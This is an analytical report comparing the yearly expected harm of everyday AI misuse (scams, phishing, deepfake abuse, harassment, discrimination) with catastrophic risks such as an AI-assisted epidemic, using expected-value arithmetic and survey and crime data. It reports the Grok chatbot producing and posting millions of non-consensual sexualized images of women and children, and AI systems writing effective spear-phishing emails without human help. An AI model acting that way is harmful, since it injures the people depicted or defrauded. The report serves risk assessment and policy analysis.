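# Everyday AI Misuse and Catastrophic AI Risk: Comparing Their Expected Harm

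## The two kinds of harm and how they are compared

People already use artificial intelligence to defraud, harass and sexually humiliate others, and companies and public agencies use it in ways that discriminate. These harms happen every day, and each case is limited in size. Many researchers also fear that AI will help to cause a disaster, such as an engineered epidemic or an attack on a country's power supply. Such a disaster may never happen, but it could kill millions of people. Comparing the two kinds of harm means putting both on one scale, usually harm per year. The result can help developers, auditors and governments decide which harms to look for when they test the most capable AI models.

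In May 2026, Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, got a call from a man who said a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter. He played what sounded like the daughter crying for help. Del Mastro followed his instructions for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico, as Arshad reported in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (2026). Her daughter had been at work the whole time. In tests by the security firm McAfee, three seconds of speech were enough to clone a voice with an 85% match. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints about internet crime, shows that victims claimed losses of over $5 million to such "distress" scams in 2025. If each victim had lost as much as Del Mastro, there would have been about 900 cases. Many victims never complain to the FBI, so the true number is probably in the thousands.

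In the hypothetical epidemic, a small group that wants to start one has money and a laboratory but no trained virologist, and an AI model supplies the missing expertise. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) explain why this worries them in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. They begin with Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that hoped to bring about the end of the world and whose 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800. They cite an estimate that some 30,000 people have the skills and access to make new pathogens, and they expect AI assistants to multiply that number. A disease can also spread from person to person, unlike the gas used in the subway attack. The omicron variant of COVID-19 had infected a quarter of the US population within 100 days of its detection. There is no known case of an AI-assisted epidemic, and there will probably be none this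 year.

Del Mastro's case belongs to the *frequent harms*: harms from AI that occur many times a year and are each limited in size. So do abusive imagery, harassment and discriminatory decisions. The epidemic is an example of *tail risk*, the risk of a rare event whose harm is far larger than that of ordinary events. (The "tail" is the thin far end of a probability distribution.)

Some frequent harm comes from ordinary use of AI rather than misuse. A landlord may screen tenants with AI only to save time, but the software can wrongly reject an applicant, who then cannot find out why, as the security researcher Nicholas Carlini observes in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (2025). Discrimination often arises this way, when people use a product for its intended purpose. Assessors who consider only what a criminal could do with a model will miss it.

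### Expected harm

*Expected harm* is the sum, over possible outcomes, of probability times size of harm, stated here per year. For deliberate attacks, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, break it into three factors:

expected harm = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

They calculate this for each route an attacker might take and add up the results. The same formula can be applied to discrimination by counting decisions instead of attempts and wrongful refusals instead of successes.

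AI can raise any of the factors, and the increase in an attacker's number of attacks, success rate or damage is called *uplift*. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of ransomware gangs that use AI to harvest email addresses, write malware and compose phishing messages. Each step takes less skill and time, so the gangs attack and succeed more often. The most important factor isn't obvious in advance. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and found uplift from the AI of the time in seven of them, but no single factor was the main source. The paper advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers yet.

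*AI-attributable harm* is the harm that would not have occurred without AI. It differs from all harm in which AI was used, because some of that harm would have occurred anyway. For example, criminals staged fake kidnappings before anyone could clone a voice, and some would do so today without AI. To calculate AI-attributable harm, we do the multiplication once for the world as it is and once for a world without AI, then subtract the second result from the first. The inputs below are invented to show the arithmetic.

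| | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-kidnapping calls, with AI | 1,000,000 | 0.5% | $5,000 | $25 million |
| Fake-kidnapping calls, without AI | 400,000 | 0.25% | $5,000 | $5 million |
| Engineered epidemic, with AI | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 million deaths | 100 deaths |
| Engineered epidemic, without AI | 5 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 million deaths | 25 deaths |

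Suppose callers used a cloned voice in all million calls. AI then played a part in $25 million of losses, but only $20 million of that is attributable to it. For the epidemic, AI adds 75 expected deaths a year.

The 75 deaths are an average over possible years, which nobody will ever observe. In almost every year the real number would be zero, and in a very bad year it would be a million. Surveys and police records provide an imperfect check on scam losses afterwards. The epidemic figure depends entirely on its inputs, and for some catastrophes there is little evidence to base them on. When Anterola and colleagues applied their method to biological risk, they concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a number.

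### Deaths and dollars

To compare 75 deaths with $20 million, we need to convert deaths into dollars. Governments do this with the *value of a statistical life*, the sum they use to price small reductions in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently sets it at $14.2 million, in a revision that took effect in March 2026. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and the department adjusts it for changes in prices and real incomes.

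This sum is based on what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death, not on what a person would accept in return for dying. The department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) notes that people weigh safety against money in many private decisions, such as which job to take and which product to buy. If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent, on average, one death.

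At that rate, the 75 expected deaths come to about $1.07 billion a year, roughly fifty times the $20 million from the calls. But if the epidemic were a hundred times less likely, the calls would cause more expected harm. Nobody can yet say with confidence which probability is closer to the truth, and much of the disagreement about AI risk is over this question. The exchange rate is also open to question, because it comes from American choices about small personal risks, and applying it to an event that kills a million people assumes that a million deaths at once are exactly a million times as bad as one.

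### One event or a year's total

Some rules exclude frequent harms before anyone calculates expected harm. A *per-event trigger* counts harm as catastrophic only if a single incident passes a set size. An *annual aggregate* is the total harm from all incidents of one kind in a year. Anterola and colleagues point out that California's AI safety law, SB 53, uses a per-event trigger of one billion dollars in damage, so the threshold does not apply to the annual aggregate cost of cybercrime.

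The choice makes a large difference to how fraud is counted. The FBI received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, or about $40,000 each. Even the $25.6 million that fraudsters took from the engineering firm Arup in 2024, by faking a video call with its chief financial officer, is only about a fortieth of a billion dollars. None of these cases would meet a billion-dollar trigger for a single event, even if there were a hundred times as many of the same size. Carlini thinks mistakes by AI systems in everyday use are more likely to cause small losses to many people than one large loss. He expects firms to guard against a single failure that costs billions, but finds it "entirely plausible" that a billion dollars of harm will be spread over a few hundred million people, at a few dollars each, with hardly anyone noticing.

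### Frontier assessment

*Frontier assessment* is the testing and risk analysis of the most capable general-purpose AI models, before and after release. Developers do much of it themselves, and outside auditors and government institutes do some. According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), it draws mainly on safety evaluations, incident monitoring, and expert judgment. Money and staff limit what it can cover. Testing whether a model would help someone make a pathogen requires biologists who can judge its answers, while testing whether it discriminates in hiring requires matched applications and some knowledge of how employers use it. Specialists are scarce, and time spent on one test is not available for another, so assessors have to choose which risks to test. The main companies list three, according to Anterola and colleagues: cyberattacks, biological weapons, and AI that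 automates AI research. Fraud partly overlaps with cyberattacks, but abusive imagery, harassment and discrimination are not on the lists.

### The dispute over priorities

The dispute over which AI harms deserve attention became public in the spring of 2023. In March, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter urging AI laboratories to take a six-month pause from training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, and four of that paper's authors objected within days. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but found them "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", as quoted in Fox Business's *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.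 They were concerned with harms they called "real and present" in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded. They attributed those harms to the people and corporations that deploy automated systems, and they wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Goudarzi, 2023). Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna replied in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They pointed to wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and routine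 discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care, and accused AI companies of steering regulators towards imaginary scenarios. Bender still held this view in May 2026, when Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quoted her describing the companies' warnings as an invitation to "look over here", away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers.

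The critics hold that present harm is large, which can be checked by counting. They also hold that the catastrophe is imaginary, which amounts to giving it a probability close to zero. The formula can show how low that probability would have to be for present harm to exceed the expected harm from catastrophe. The critics may well be right to suspect the companies' motives, but that would not change either total.

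Those who give priority to catastrophic risk emphasize irreversible harm. Hendrycks and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety conceded in 2023 that AI was not yet advanced enough to contribute to every risk they discussed. They still called for action, because waiting for better systems might mean acting too late and because a single malicious or reckless group can cause a disaster. The gravest risks they describe are catastrophes from which humanity could never recover. The best-known book-length defence of this position is *The Precipice* (2020), by the philosopher Toby Ord. In Ord's view, extinction would kill everyone now alive and also eliminate the whole future their descendants might have had. If that future counts in full, even a very small probability of extinction can outweigh any number of scams.

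In *AI Is an Existential Threat*, a 2023 essay in Scientific American, an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston sided with neither camp. The essay calls voice-clone scams and biased loan decisions "big problems" but "hardly cataclysmic", and says AI is nowhere near doing damage like that of COVID-19, which killed almost 7 million people. It judges each harm by its worst single event and does not add up the small ones. Its confidence about what AI cannot do is also out of date, since the evaluations summarized in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* commonly find high-risk capabilities in cyberattacks, in access to dangerous knowledge and in carrying out long tasks.

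Others declined to choose between present and future harms. In 2023 Alondra Nelson, who had recently left the White House, cited the view of a working group at the Institute for Advanced Study that present-day harms and uncertain future hazards both "warrant urgent attention" (VentureBeat, *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*). Carlini made a longer case in 2025, in the week between leaving Google and starting at Anthropic. He places all the harms on one spectrum, ordered by how capable the AI would have to be, from phishing and mass surveillance through job losses to human extinction. He describes mistakes by AI systems in ordinary use as "individually small, but in aggregate massive". He considers extinction less likely than the other harms, and says that if it happens, it will happen after them. He therefore concludes that people who fear extinction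 should begin with the harms that the public already believes in, since policies against those can later be extended.

Carlini acknowledges two ways this could fail. If AI went from generally capable to superhuman within days or weeks, there would be no time to learn from smaller harms. Or the smaller harms might arrive and people might get used to them. His argument concerns how to win people over and in what order. He does not address how an assessor who already accepts that both kinds of harm are real should assign a staff of ten.

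### The steps of the comparison

That decision requires totals for both kinds of harm. Fraud is the easiest place to start because its losses are already measured in dollars. Abuse, harassment and discrimination have no market price and need some other measure. Tail risk requires estimates of how likely rare catastrophes are and how large they would be. Cybercrime needs separate treatment because the same model can help with both petty theft and an attack on a power grid.

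With figures on both sides, comparing expected values gives a first answer. The *break-even probability* is the yearly probability at which a catastrophe of a given size has the same expected harm as the frequent harms. In the invented example, a catastrophe with a million deaths has the same expected harm as $20 million of AI-attributable losses if its probability is about 1 in 700,000 a year. If the AI-attributable risk of the epidemic is higher than that, the epidemic has the greater expected harm.

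Some people give certain harms more weight than plain expected value does. *Severity weighting* gives large harms more than proportional weight, whether size is measured per victim or per event. *Irreversibility weighting* gives extra weight to harms that cannot be repaired or that remove future choices. It can also apply to small harms that build up until a society can no longer undo them. Either method can change whether everyday misuse or catastrophic risk counts as worse, and so which harms belong on an assessor's list.

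## Counting the yearly cost of AI-enabled fraud

People reported $20.877 billion in internet crime losses to the FBI in 2025. Complaints that mention AI account for 4.3% of that sum, or $893 million, a figure that has appeared in headlines as the cost of AI fraud. It leaves out many losses because most victims never complain to the FBI, and many cannot tell whether the scammer used AI. It also includes some losses that AI did not cause. Stolen money is also only a rough measure of harm, because the thief still has it and victims lose more than money.

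### Reported losses

The FBI first tracked AI as a separate label in 2025, and investment fraud caused most of the AI-linked losses that year, according to PPC Land's *AI linked fraud costs Americans 893 million FBI reports for 2025*. It accounted for 4,356 of the 22,364 complaints that mention AI and for $632 million in losses, or about $145,000 per complaint. The other 18,000 complaints averaged about $14,500. In one common version of the investment fraud, victims see faked videos of celebrities or executives endorsing an investment club. People aged 60 and over filed only 3,143 of the AI complaints but lost $352 million, almost two-fifths of the total.

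The label applies only when the person filing the complaint mentions AI, so it misses victims who didn't realize AI was involved. Business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or a supplier to redirect a payment, cost victims over $3 billion, but only $30 million of that carries the AI label. A clerk who gets a fluent email from a fake chief executive cannot tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. The bureau concludes that "many victims do not realize the extent AI may be involved in scams", as quoted by PPC Land. The label may also include scams that used no AI. For example, some fake investment platforms advertise an "AI trading bot", and a complaint that repeats this claim could receive the label.

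The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, received 3 million fraud reports in 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion, up from 2.6 million reports and just over $12 billion the year before. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, the agency's database draws on nearly 180 sources, including other government agencies. The same loss can therefore appear in both the FTC's and the FBI's totals, and adding them would count it twice. The FBI's total also includes data breaches and ransomware, and fraud made up $17.7 billion of it.

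### Losses that nobody reports

Surveys reach victims who never reported the fraud to anyone. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) surveyed a representative sample of 5,173 adults, online or by mail, about whether a scammer had deceived them into losing money during 2025. Of these, 5.8% had personally lost money, an average of $4,371 each. Scaled up to 267 million American adults, that comes to about 15 million victims and $68 billion in losses.

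A few very large losses drive this total. The median scam in the survey cost $500, while the mean, including scams against other members of the household, was $5,578. Gallup's 95% confidence interval for the national loss accordingly runs from $33 billion to $114 billion. The survey also leaves out companies and children, most identity theft and card fraud, and every scam except the household's most costly one. Those omissions make the estimate too low. In the other direction, Gallup counted the money originally lost, even if the victim later got some of it back. (Two-thirds recovered nothing.)

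Another approach is to multiply reported losses by a factor for under-reporting. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) applies a factor of about seven to the losses reported to the FBI. The FTC has estimated that fraud may have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, according to The Spokesman-Review. These totals are two to three times Gallup's, largely because of the choice of factor.

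*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) uses a factor of about 20 to estimate the number of victims of deepfake investment scams. The method borrows from epidemiology. An analyst first writes a question in a fixed form. For these scams, the question is how many US residents exposed to online investment scams with AI-generated video, images or voices lose money in a calendar year. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately, because a rising incident count may only mean that more people are encountering the technology or that journalists are paying it more attention. The problem is "escalating" if exposure and harm per exposure both rise, and "mitigating" if exposure rises but harm per exposure falls. If the evidence does not show the direction, the analyst labels the question "unclassifiable".

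News reports captured few of the deepfake scams. A public database of AI incidents held only 13 matching entries for 2024 and 21 for 2025, so Mengesha and colleagues used complaints to the FBI about cryptocurrency investment fraud, which numbered about 42,000 in 2024 and 62,000 in 2025. Surveys from 2005 to 2017 had found that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. Dividing the complaints by that rate gives roughly 850,000 victims in 2024 and 1.24 million in 2025.

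The estimate's weak point is its assumption that all these scams used deepfakes. The FBI associates this kind of fraud with synthetic media, but only 4,356 investment complaints of any kind mentioned AI in 2025, so the true number of deepfake victims could be a small fraction of 1.24 million. Mengesha and colleagues rate their confidence as low and call the trend unclassifiable, because failed attempts go unreported and nobody knows how many people scammers approached. They think it more likely than not that exposure is growing faster than harm, which would mean people are getting better at spotting fakes.

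A factor of 20 may be reasonable for victims, but it would be far too high for dollars. The cryptocurrency complaints involved about $7.3 billion in losses, and twenty times that is $146 billion, more than double Gallup's estimate of $68 billion for scams of every kind. People report large losses more often than small ones. In Gallup's survey, victims told the FTC or federal law enforcement about 3% of scams that cost less than $125, but about 20% of those that cost $2,000 or more. Larger scams account for most of the money, so a factor of about five would be better for dollars. This is consistent with the FTC's $15.9 billion, which is 23% of Gallup's total. Gallup's total is therefore a better basis for the dollar count than the larger ones, despite its wide margin.

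### The share that involved AI

In 12% of the scams that people described to Gallup, the victim or someone in the household thought AI or a deepfake had played a part. That would be about 1.8 million victims. If those scams cost as much as the average scam, they would account for 12% of the $68 billion in total losses, or about $8 billion, which is nine times the FBI's figure. The confidence interval for total losses alone gives a range of $4 billion to $14 billion.

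| Method | Total losses, 2025 | AI share | Losses involving AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI complaints, uncorrected | $20.9 billion | 4.3% | $0.9 billion |
| Gallup's total, FBI's share | $68 billion | 4.3% | $2.9 billion |
| Consumer Federation of America | $148.2 billion | 4.3% | $6.3 billion |
| Gallup's total and share | $68 billion | 12% | $8.2 billion |

The $148.2 billion total already includes the Consumer Federation's $6.3 billion, because the FBI applies its AI label across types of crime. The Federation, however, describes the $6.3 billion as an addition to the total.

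Part of the difference between the two AI shares comes from how people were prompted. Gallup asked every victim about AI, while the FBI waits for victims to mention it themselves, and only 2.2% do. Neither checks the recording or the email. A victim may mistake a cloned voice for a real one, or may blame AI for a call made by a good mimic. The 12% also comes from a small group. Only 472 people in the survey described a scam in their household, so fewer than 60 reported one involving AI.

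It is also unclear whether AI scams cost victims the average amount. The average loss in the FBI's AI complaints is nearly twice that in its complaints overall, and applying this ratio would raise the $8 billion estimate to about $16 billion. However, the AI complaints come disproportionately from investment fraud, where victims lose the most. Someone who buys shoes from a fake shop with AI-generated photographs may lose $60 and never report it to the FBI. The average is a reasonable assumption until a larger survey measures losses from AI scams.

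### The share that AI caused

Most of the uncertainty is in the last step, from losses that involved AI to AI-attributable losses. Suppose scammers who use AI take in *R* times as much money as the same people would have taken without it. The AI-attributable share of their takings is then

attributable share = 1 − 1/*R*

In the invented example of the kidnapping calls, losses rose from $5 million to $25 million, so *R* was 5 and the share was 80%. If AI only replaces an equally effective method, *R* is 1 and the share is zero. To find *R*, we would need to know how AI changes the number of attempts, their success rate and the loss per success.

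Trials of phishing emails give some evidence about the success rate. In 2024, for *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Fred Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues sent emails to 101 volunteers and recorded who clicked on the link. Generic phishing emails drew clicks from 12% of their recipients. Spear phishing emails, which are tailored to each recipient, drew clicks from 54% when human experts did the research and writing, 54% when an AI system did both by itself, and 56% when a human checked the AI's work.

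The share of a scammer's takings attributable to AI depends on what the scammer would have done without it. If they would have sent generic emails, AI multiplied their success rate by 4.5, and 78% of the takings would be attributable to it. If they already wrote like an expert, AI saved them hours of work but didn't raise the success rate of each message. The groups averaged about 25 people, so each of the 54% figures has a margin of error of roughly 20 points. The trial also counted clicks, and many people who click on a link never hand over money.

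AI had improved quickly by then. In a 2023 trial with 112 participants, Heiding and other colleagues found that emails written by GPT-4 drew clicks from 30% to 44% of recipients, compared with 69% to 79% for emails that people wrote using a set of rules about what makes phishing convincing. The models in both trials are now well behind the best available, so scammers may be able to produce more effective emails today.

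The number of attempts is harder to study because it depends on how many criminals have taken up AI. Mengesha and colleagues report that the proportion of malicious emails written by AI had doubled by the second half of 2024. They also cite a Verizon analysis of 793 malicious users whom Anthropic identified on its Claude models between March 2025 and February 2026. The median user wanted help with about 15 attack techniques, and a few asked about 40 or more. Verizon concluded that AI mainly lets attackers automate and scale up methods they already know. This analysis concerns hacking more than scams. It also covers only people who were caught misusing one company's AI, so it cannot show what fraction of criminals use AI.

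Long-run trends do not settle the matter either. Losses reported to the FBI rose about 145%, from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and reported losses doubled over the next three years, a fast rise but slower than before. Something other than chatbots was driving fraud up, and cryptocurrency is an obvious candidate, since it figured in more than half of the 2025 losses. Still, growth might have slowed much more if scammers had not had AI.

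The cryptocurrency scams also show how AI can replace an older method without adding victims. Criminal groups in Southeast Asia run many of these scams from compounds where they force trafficked people to befriend targets over weeks of messages. If a gang uses a chatbot for those conversations and approaches the same number of targets, it needs fewer captives, but its victims lose about as much as before, so AI is involved in every theft without having caused any of them. If the gang uses the chatbot to talk to ten times as many people, most of the new losses are attributable to AI, though some of the new victims would have lost the same savings to a different scammer.

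Better detection of AI would not remove this problem. If nearly all scammers turned out to use a chatbot to polish their English, the losses involving AI would rise from $8 billion towards $68 billion, but no additional victim would have lost money. The share of those losses attributable to AI would be correspondingly smaller. Mengesha and colleagues make the related point that a full analysis should subtract any harm that AI prevents by displacing other causes.

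For the comparison with catastrophes, a reasonable guess is that half of the $8 billion is attributable to AI, or about $4 billion a year. Many scammers are unskilled and gain a lot from AI, but organized groups were already skilled and large. Attributing a quarter of the low estimate of $4 billion to AI would give $1 billion, and attributing 80% of the high estimate of $14 billion would give about $11 billion. These shares are judgements. Better phishing trials alone would do little to narrow them, and data on how many people scammers approach before and after adopting AI would help more.

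### Costs beyond the stolen money

When Deborah Del Mastro wired $5,400 to Mexico, somebody there could spend the money she lost. Economists call this a *transfer*, and if everyone's gains count equally, it costs society nothing. A death in an epidemic is different because nobody else receives the years that the victim loses. Treating stolen money as a transfer therefore makes the estimated harm from fraud much smaller but leaves the estimate for catastrophes unchanged.

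There are good reasons not to write off the whole $4 billion this way. Many people would not let a thief's gain offset any of a victim's loss. A government that counts only its own residents' welfare would also treat money sent to a foreign gang as lost. Even if the thief's gain does count, theft uses up resources. As Gordon Tullock argued in *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967), thieves put effort into stealing and owners spend money on protection, and both could have produced something useful. Finally, the money often comes from people who need it badly. Among households earning less than $80,000 a year, 58% of those hit by a scam told Gallup that it had caused moderate or severe financial hardship.

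Victims also lose time, and some suffer physical or emotional distress. In *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches*, Alkarmi, Sarabi and Liu (2026) put a dollar value on these losses. They pooled six waves of a national survey between 2008 and 2021, which included 41,091 victims of identity theft. For each victim, they added up the money lost, the value of the hours spent sorting out the problem, and the cost of treating the distress. They also found a significant rise in thefts after a very large data breach, allowing a month or two for victims to notice.

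Even the lower estimate of the harm from the 2013 breach at the retailer Target was 16 times what the company paid in settlements. Estimates for the 2017 breach at Equifax, a credit-reporting company, ranged from $264 million to $1.72 billion, compared with a settlement capped at $700 million. This second step attempts to attribute thefts to a breach by comparing the thefts that followed it with those expected without it. A similar before-and-after study could be tried for AI, but criminals did not all get access to chatbots on the same date.

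Alkarmi and colleagues' cost per victim should not be applied directly to scams. Banks often refund identity theft, while most scam victims in Gallup's survey got nothing back. The cost per victim in their study also fell after 2016, probably because of chip cards and better fraud detection, and neither stops a person from sending money willingly. Their method would also miss most of the distress, because it prices only what leads to medical spending. In Gallup's survey, 73% of people in scammed households said the scam had harmed their mental health or wellbeing, and 28% called the effect very negative. Many of the 20 people Gallup interviewed at length felt that the emotional effects outweighed the financial ones. If that were true of victims in general, including distress would at least double the $4 billion.

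Suicide could matter as much, even if it is very rare. PPC Land reports that an FBI operation that contacts people while they are being drawn into cryptocurrency scams referred 38 of them to a specialist for suicide intervention. Nobody knows how many scam victims take their own lives. Half of the 1.8 million victims of AI scams is 900,000 people. If one in 10,000 of them died by suicide because of the scam, there would be 90 deaths a year, a loss of about $1.3 billion at $14.2 million per death. At one in 100,000, the loss would be $130 million. A careful study of deaths among victims would therefore improve the total more than a more precise figure for the money lost.

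Scams waste people's time even when they fail. About 41% of adults told Gallup that scammers try to reach them at least once a day. If each of those people spends one minute a day checking and deleting messages, together they lose some 670 million hours a year, worth about $13 billion at $20 an hour. That is several times the amount stolen that is attributable to AI, although most of those attempts probably don't involve AI. Fear of scams also costs honest businesses sales. One victim in the Gallup study had wanted to buy her daughter a necklace and earrings for her birthday. She found them again on Etsy but was too afraid to order them.

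All these estimates are for the United States, while an engineered epidemic would kill people everywhere. The US accounts for about a quarter of the world's economic output, so a crude worldwide figure for AI-attributable fraud would be four times $4 billion, or $16 billion a year, not counting distress, lost time or suicide. This figure overlaps with the estimate of $500 billion a year for global cybercrime, so adding the two would count some losses twice.

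## Counting abuse, harassment and discrimination, which have no market price

A theft of $5,400 is already measured in dollars, but a faked nude photograph or an unfair rejection is not, so an analyst has to count the cases and then decide how bad each one is. Counting them is hard because the most widely reported figures are usually numbers of images or reports, and we can't work out from either how many people were harmed.

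### Sexual imagery made without consent

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and gets it removed, counts the files its analysts assess. In 2025 they assessed 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos, according to the IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026). Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024. In the first half of 2026 the analysts assessed 6,310 AI images, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, according to Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). Girls appeared in 98% of those where the analysts recorded age and gender.

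The files came from 491 reports in 2025, up from 193, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%*. That is about 16 files per report. AI material is still a small part of what the charity handles. The count also depends on where analysts look, and one offender with a customized model can produce any number of images of the same child.

In the United States, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) counts reports, most of which come from technology companies. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 4,700 reports linked to AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. However, Amazon's AI services submitted 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, and those contained nothing that investigators could act on. Excluding those leaves about 400,000 reports linked to AI, or 2% of the 21.3 million reports of all kinds in NCMEC's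 *The Work Never Stops* (2026).

Even the 400,000 reports cover very different events. More than 145,000 concern users who put an abuse file into an AI tool without a text prompt, and 30,000 concern attempts to generate material from an uploaded file and a prompt. Another 12,000 concern abuse images that companies found in their training data. Only about 7,000 concern users who generated or possessed AI-made material, but another 133,000 contain too little information to show what the AI did. NCMEC identified just over 275 direct victims across 2024 and 2025. This is a minimum because identifying a child from an image takes police work that most reports never receive.

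Researchers have to survey people to count victims. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, worked with the charity ECPAT and with INTERPOL on household surveys in 11 countries, and estimated that at least 1.2 million children had their images turned into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. In some of the countries this was 1 child in 25. According to UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse*, the surveys covered about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 per country, so a rate of 1 in 25 rests on about 40 children. The same project later published results for 21 countries, where about 20 million children had suffered sexual exploitation or abuse online in a year and 1.1 million reported AI-generated imagery of themselves, according to The Next Web's *UNICEF study finds 60% of online child sexual abuse happens on social*. The second deepfake figure is lower even though it covers more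 countries, and the questions or definitions may have differed. The two figures also overlap, so adding them would count some children twice.

Fewer than 1% of the cases in the 21 countries were reported to anyone, so complaints are a poor measure of scale. In the first half of 2026, 420 children in Britain told a removal service that someone had faked a sexual image of them, more than the 397 who did so in all of 2025. The CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* notes that some of those images may have been made with ordinary editing software.

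There is no good yearly figure for adults. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries in which 2.2% said someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. This figure covers their whole lives up to the survey in 2023, when the tools were harder to use than they are now. *Traces of Abuse* (2026), a paper on how AI affects investigations of these offences, cites a figure of 22.6% for sexual abuse involving images of any kind, including real photographs shared without permission. AI was therefore involved for roughly a tenth of victims at that time. Researchers have done little to help these victims. Raza examined deepfake-detection papers in *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) and found that 71% concern videos of public figures, while under 1% concern intimate images made by peers.

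### The Grok images

At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Between 31 December and 8 January it produced more than 4.4 million images of all kinds, compared with about 312,000 in the previous nine days. X then limited image creation to paying users and later barred requests to put real people in revealing clothes.

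Two estimates of the sexualized share appeared in January. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group, classed 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualized, but it included men and children and treated swimwear as revealing clothing. That share of the 4.6 million images made over 11 days is about 3 million. The sample contained 101 sexualized images of children, which scales up to about 23,000.

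With a sample of that size, sampling error is only about a fifth either way for the estimate for children and almost nothing for the 3 million. There is more doubt about what the images depict, because the Center saw neither the prompts nor the original photographs and could not tell who had consented, according to the account carried by Newswav. Some users made bikini images of themselves, as Elon Musk did, and some of the people in the images may not exist. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of incidents, nonetheless describes all 3 million as non-consensual.

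Nobody has counted the victims. The research group AI Forensics collected 20,000 Grok images from the week around New Year and found that 53% showed people in minimal clothing, four-fifths of them women (*Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors*, 2026). Some 8,500 users had requested those 20,000 images, an average of two or three each (AI Forensics, *Flash Report*). The nearest guide to the number of people depicted is a forum called Mr. Deepfakes, which at its peak hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people, or about 11 each. At that ratio, 1.8 million images would mean around 160,000 women. The true number could be several times higher, because the forum specialized in celebrities and many Grok users targeted ordinary people.

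### Harassment

Most harassment leaves no file that analysts can find, so the evidence comes from surveys of victims. In January 2026, the privacy company Incogni and the National Organization for Women surveyed a representative sample of 10,000 American women. Incogni's *Online Abuse Against American Women is Escalating* (2026) reports that 27% had experienced online abuse, up from 23% a year earlier. About 1% reported AI impersonation, deepfakes, or AI-enabled stalking or monitoring. Nearly 10% of the women who had been abused said that bots or AI had targeted them.

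The AI share of online harassment is therefore between 4% and 10%, or 1.4 to 3.7 million women. Both ends of that range are uncertain because, as with scams, victims can rarely tell whether AI was involved. Incogni also has a reason to publicize the problem, since it sells a service that removes personal data from the internet. Finally, the survey doesn't show how many women were abused in a single year, which is needed for a comparison with yearly catastrophe risk.

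Rates are much higher among women in public life. *Tipping point* (Posetti, Williams and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 641 women in 119 countries for UN Women, including journalists, activists and writers. One in four had experienced abuse that involved AI, and 6% had been the target of deepfakes or other manipulated images. Doctors had diagnosed or treated anxiety or depression linked to online violence in 24% of the women, and post-traumatic stress disorder in 13%. To avoid abuse, 41% censored themselves on social media. The sample was not random, and women with the worst experiences may have been the most willing to answer. The diagnoses also relate to online violence of every kind, most of which needed no AI.

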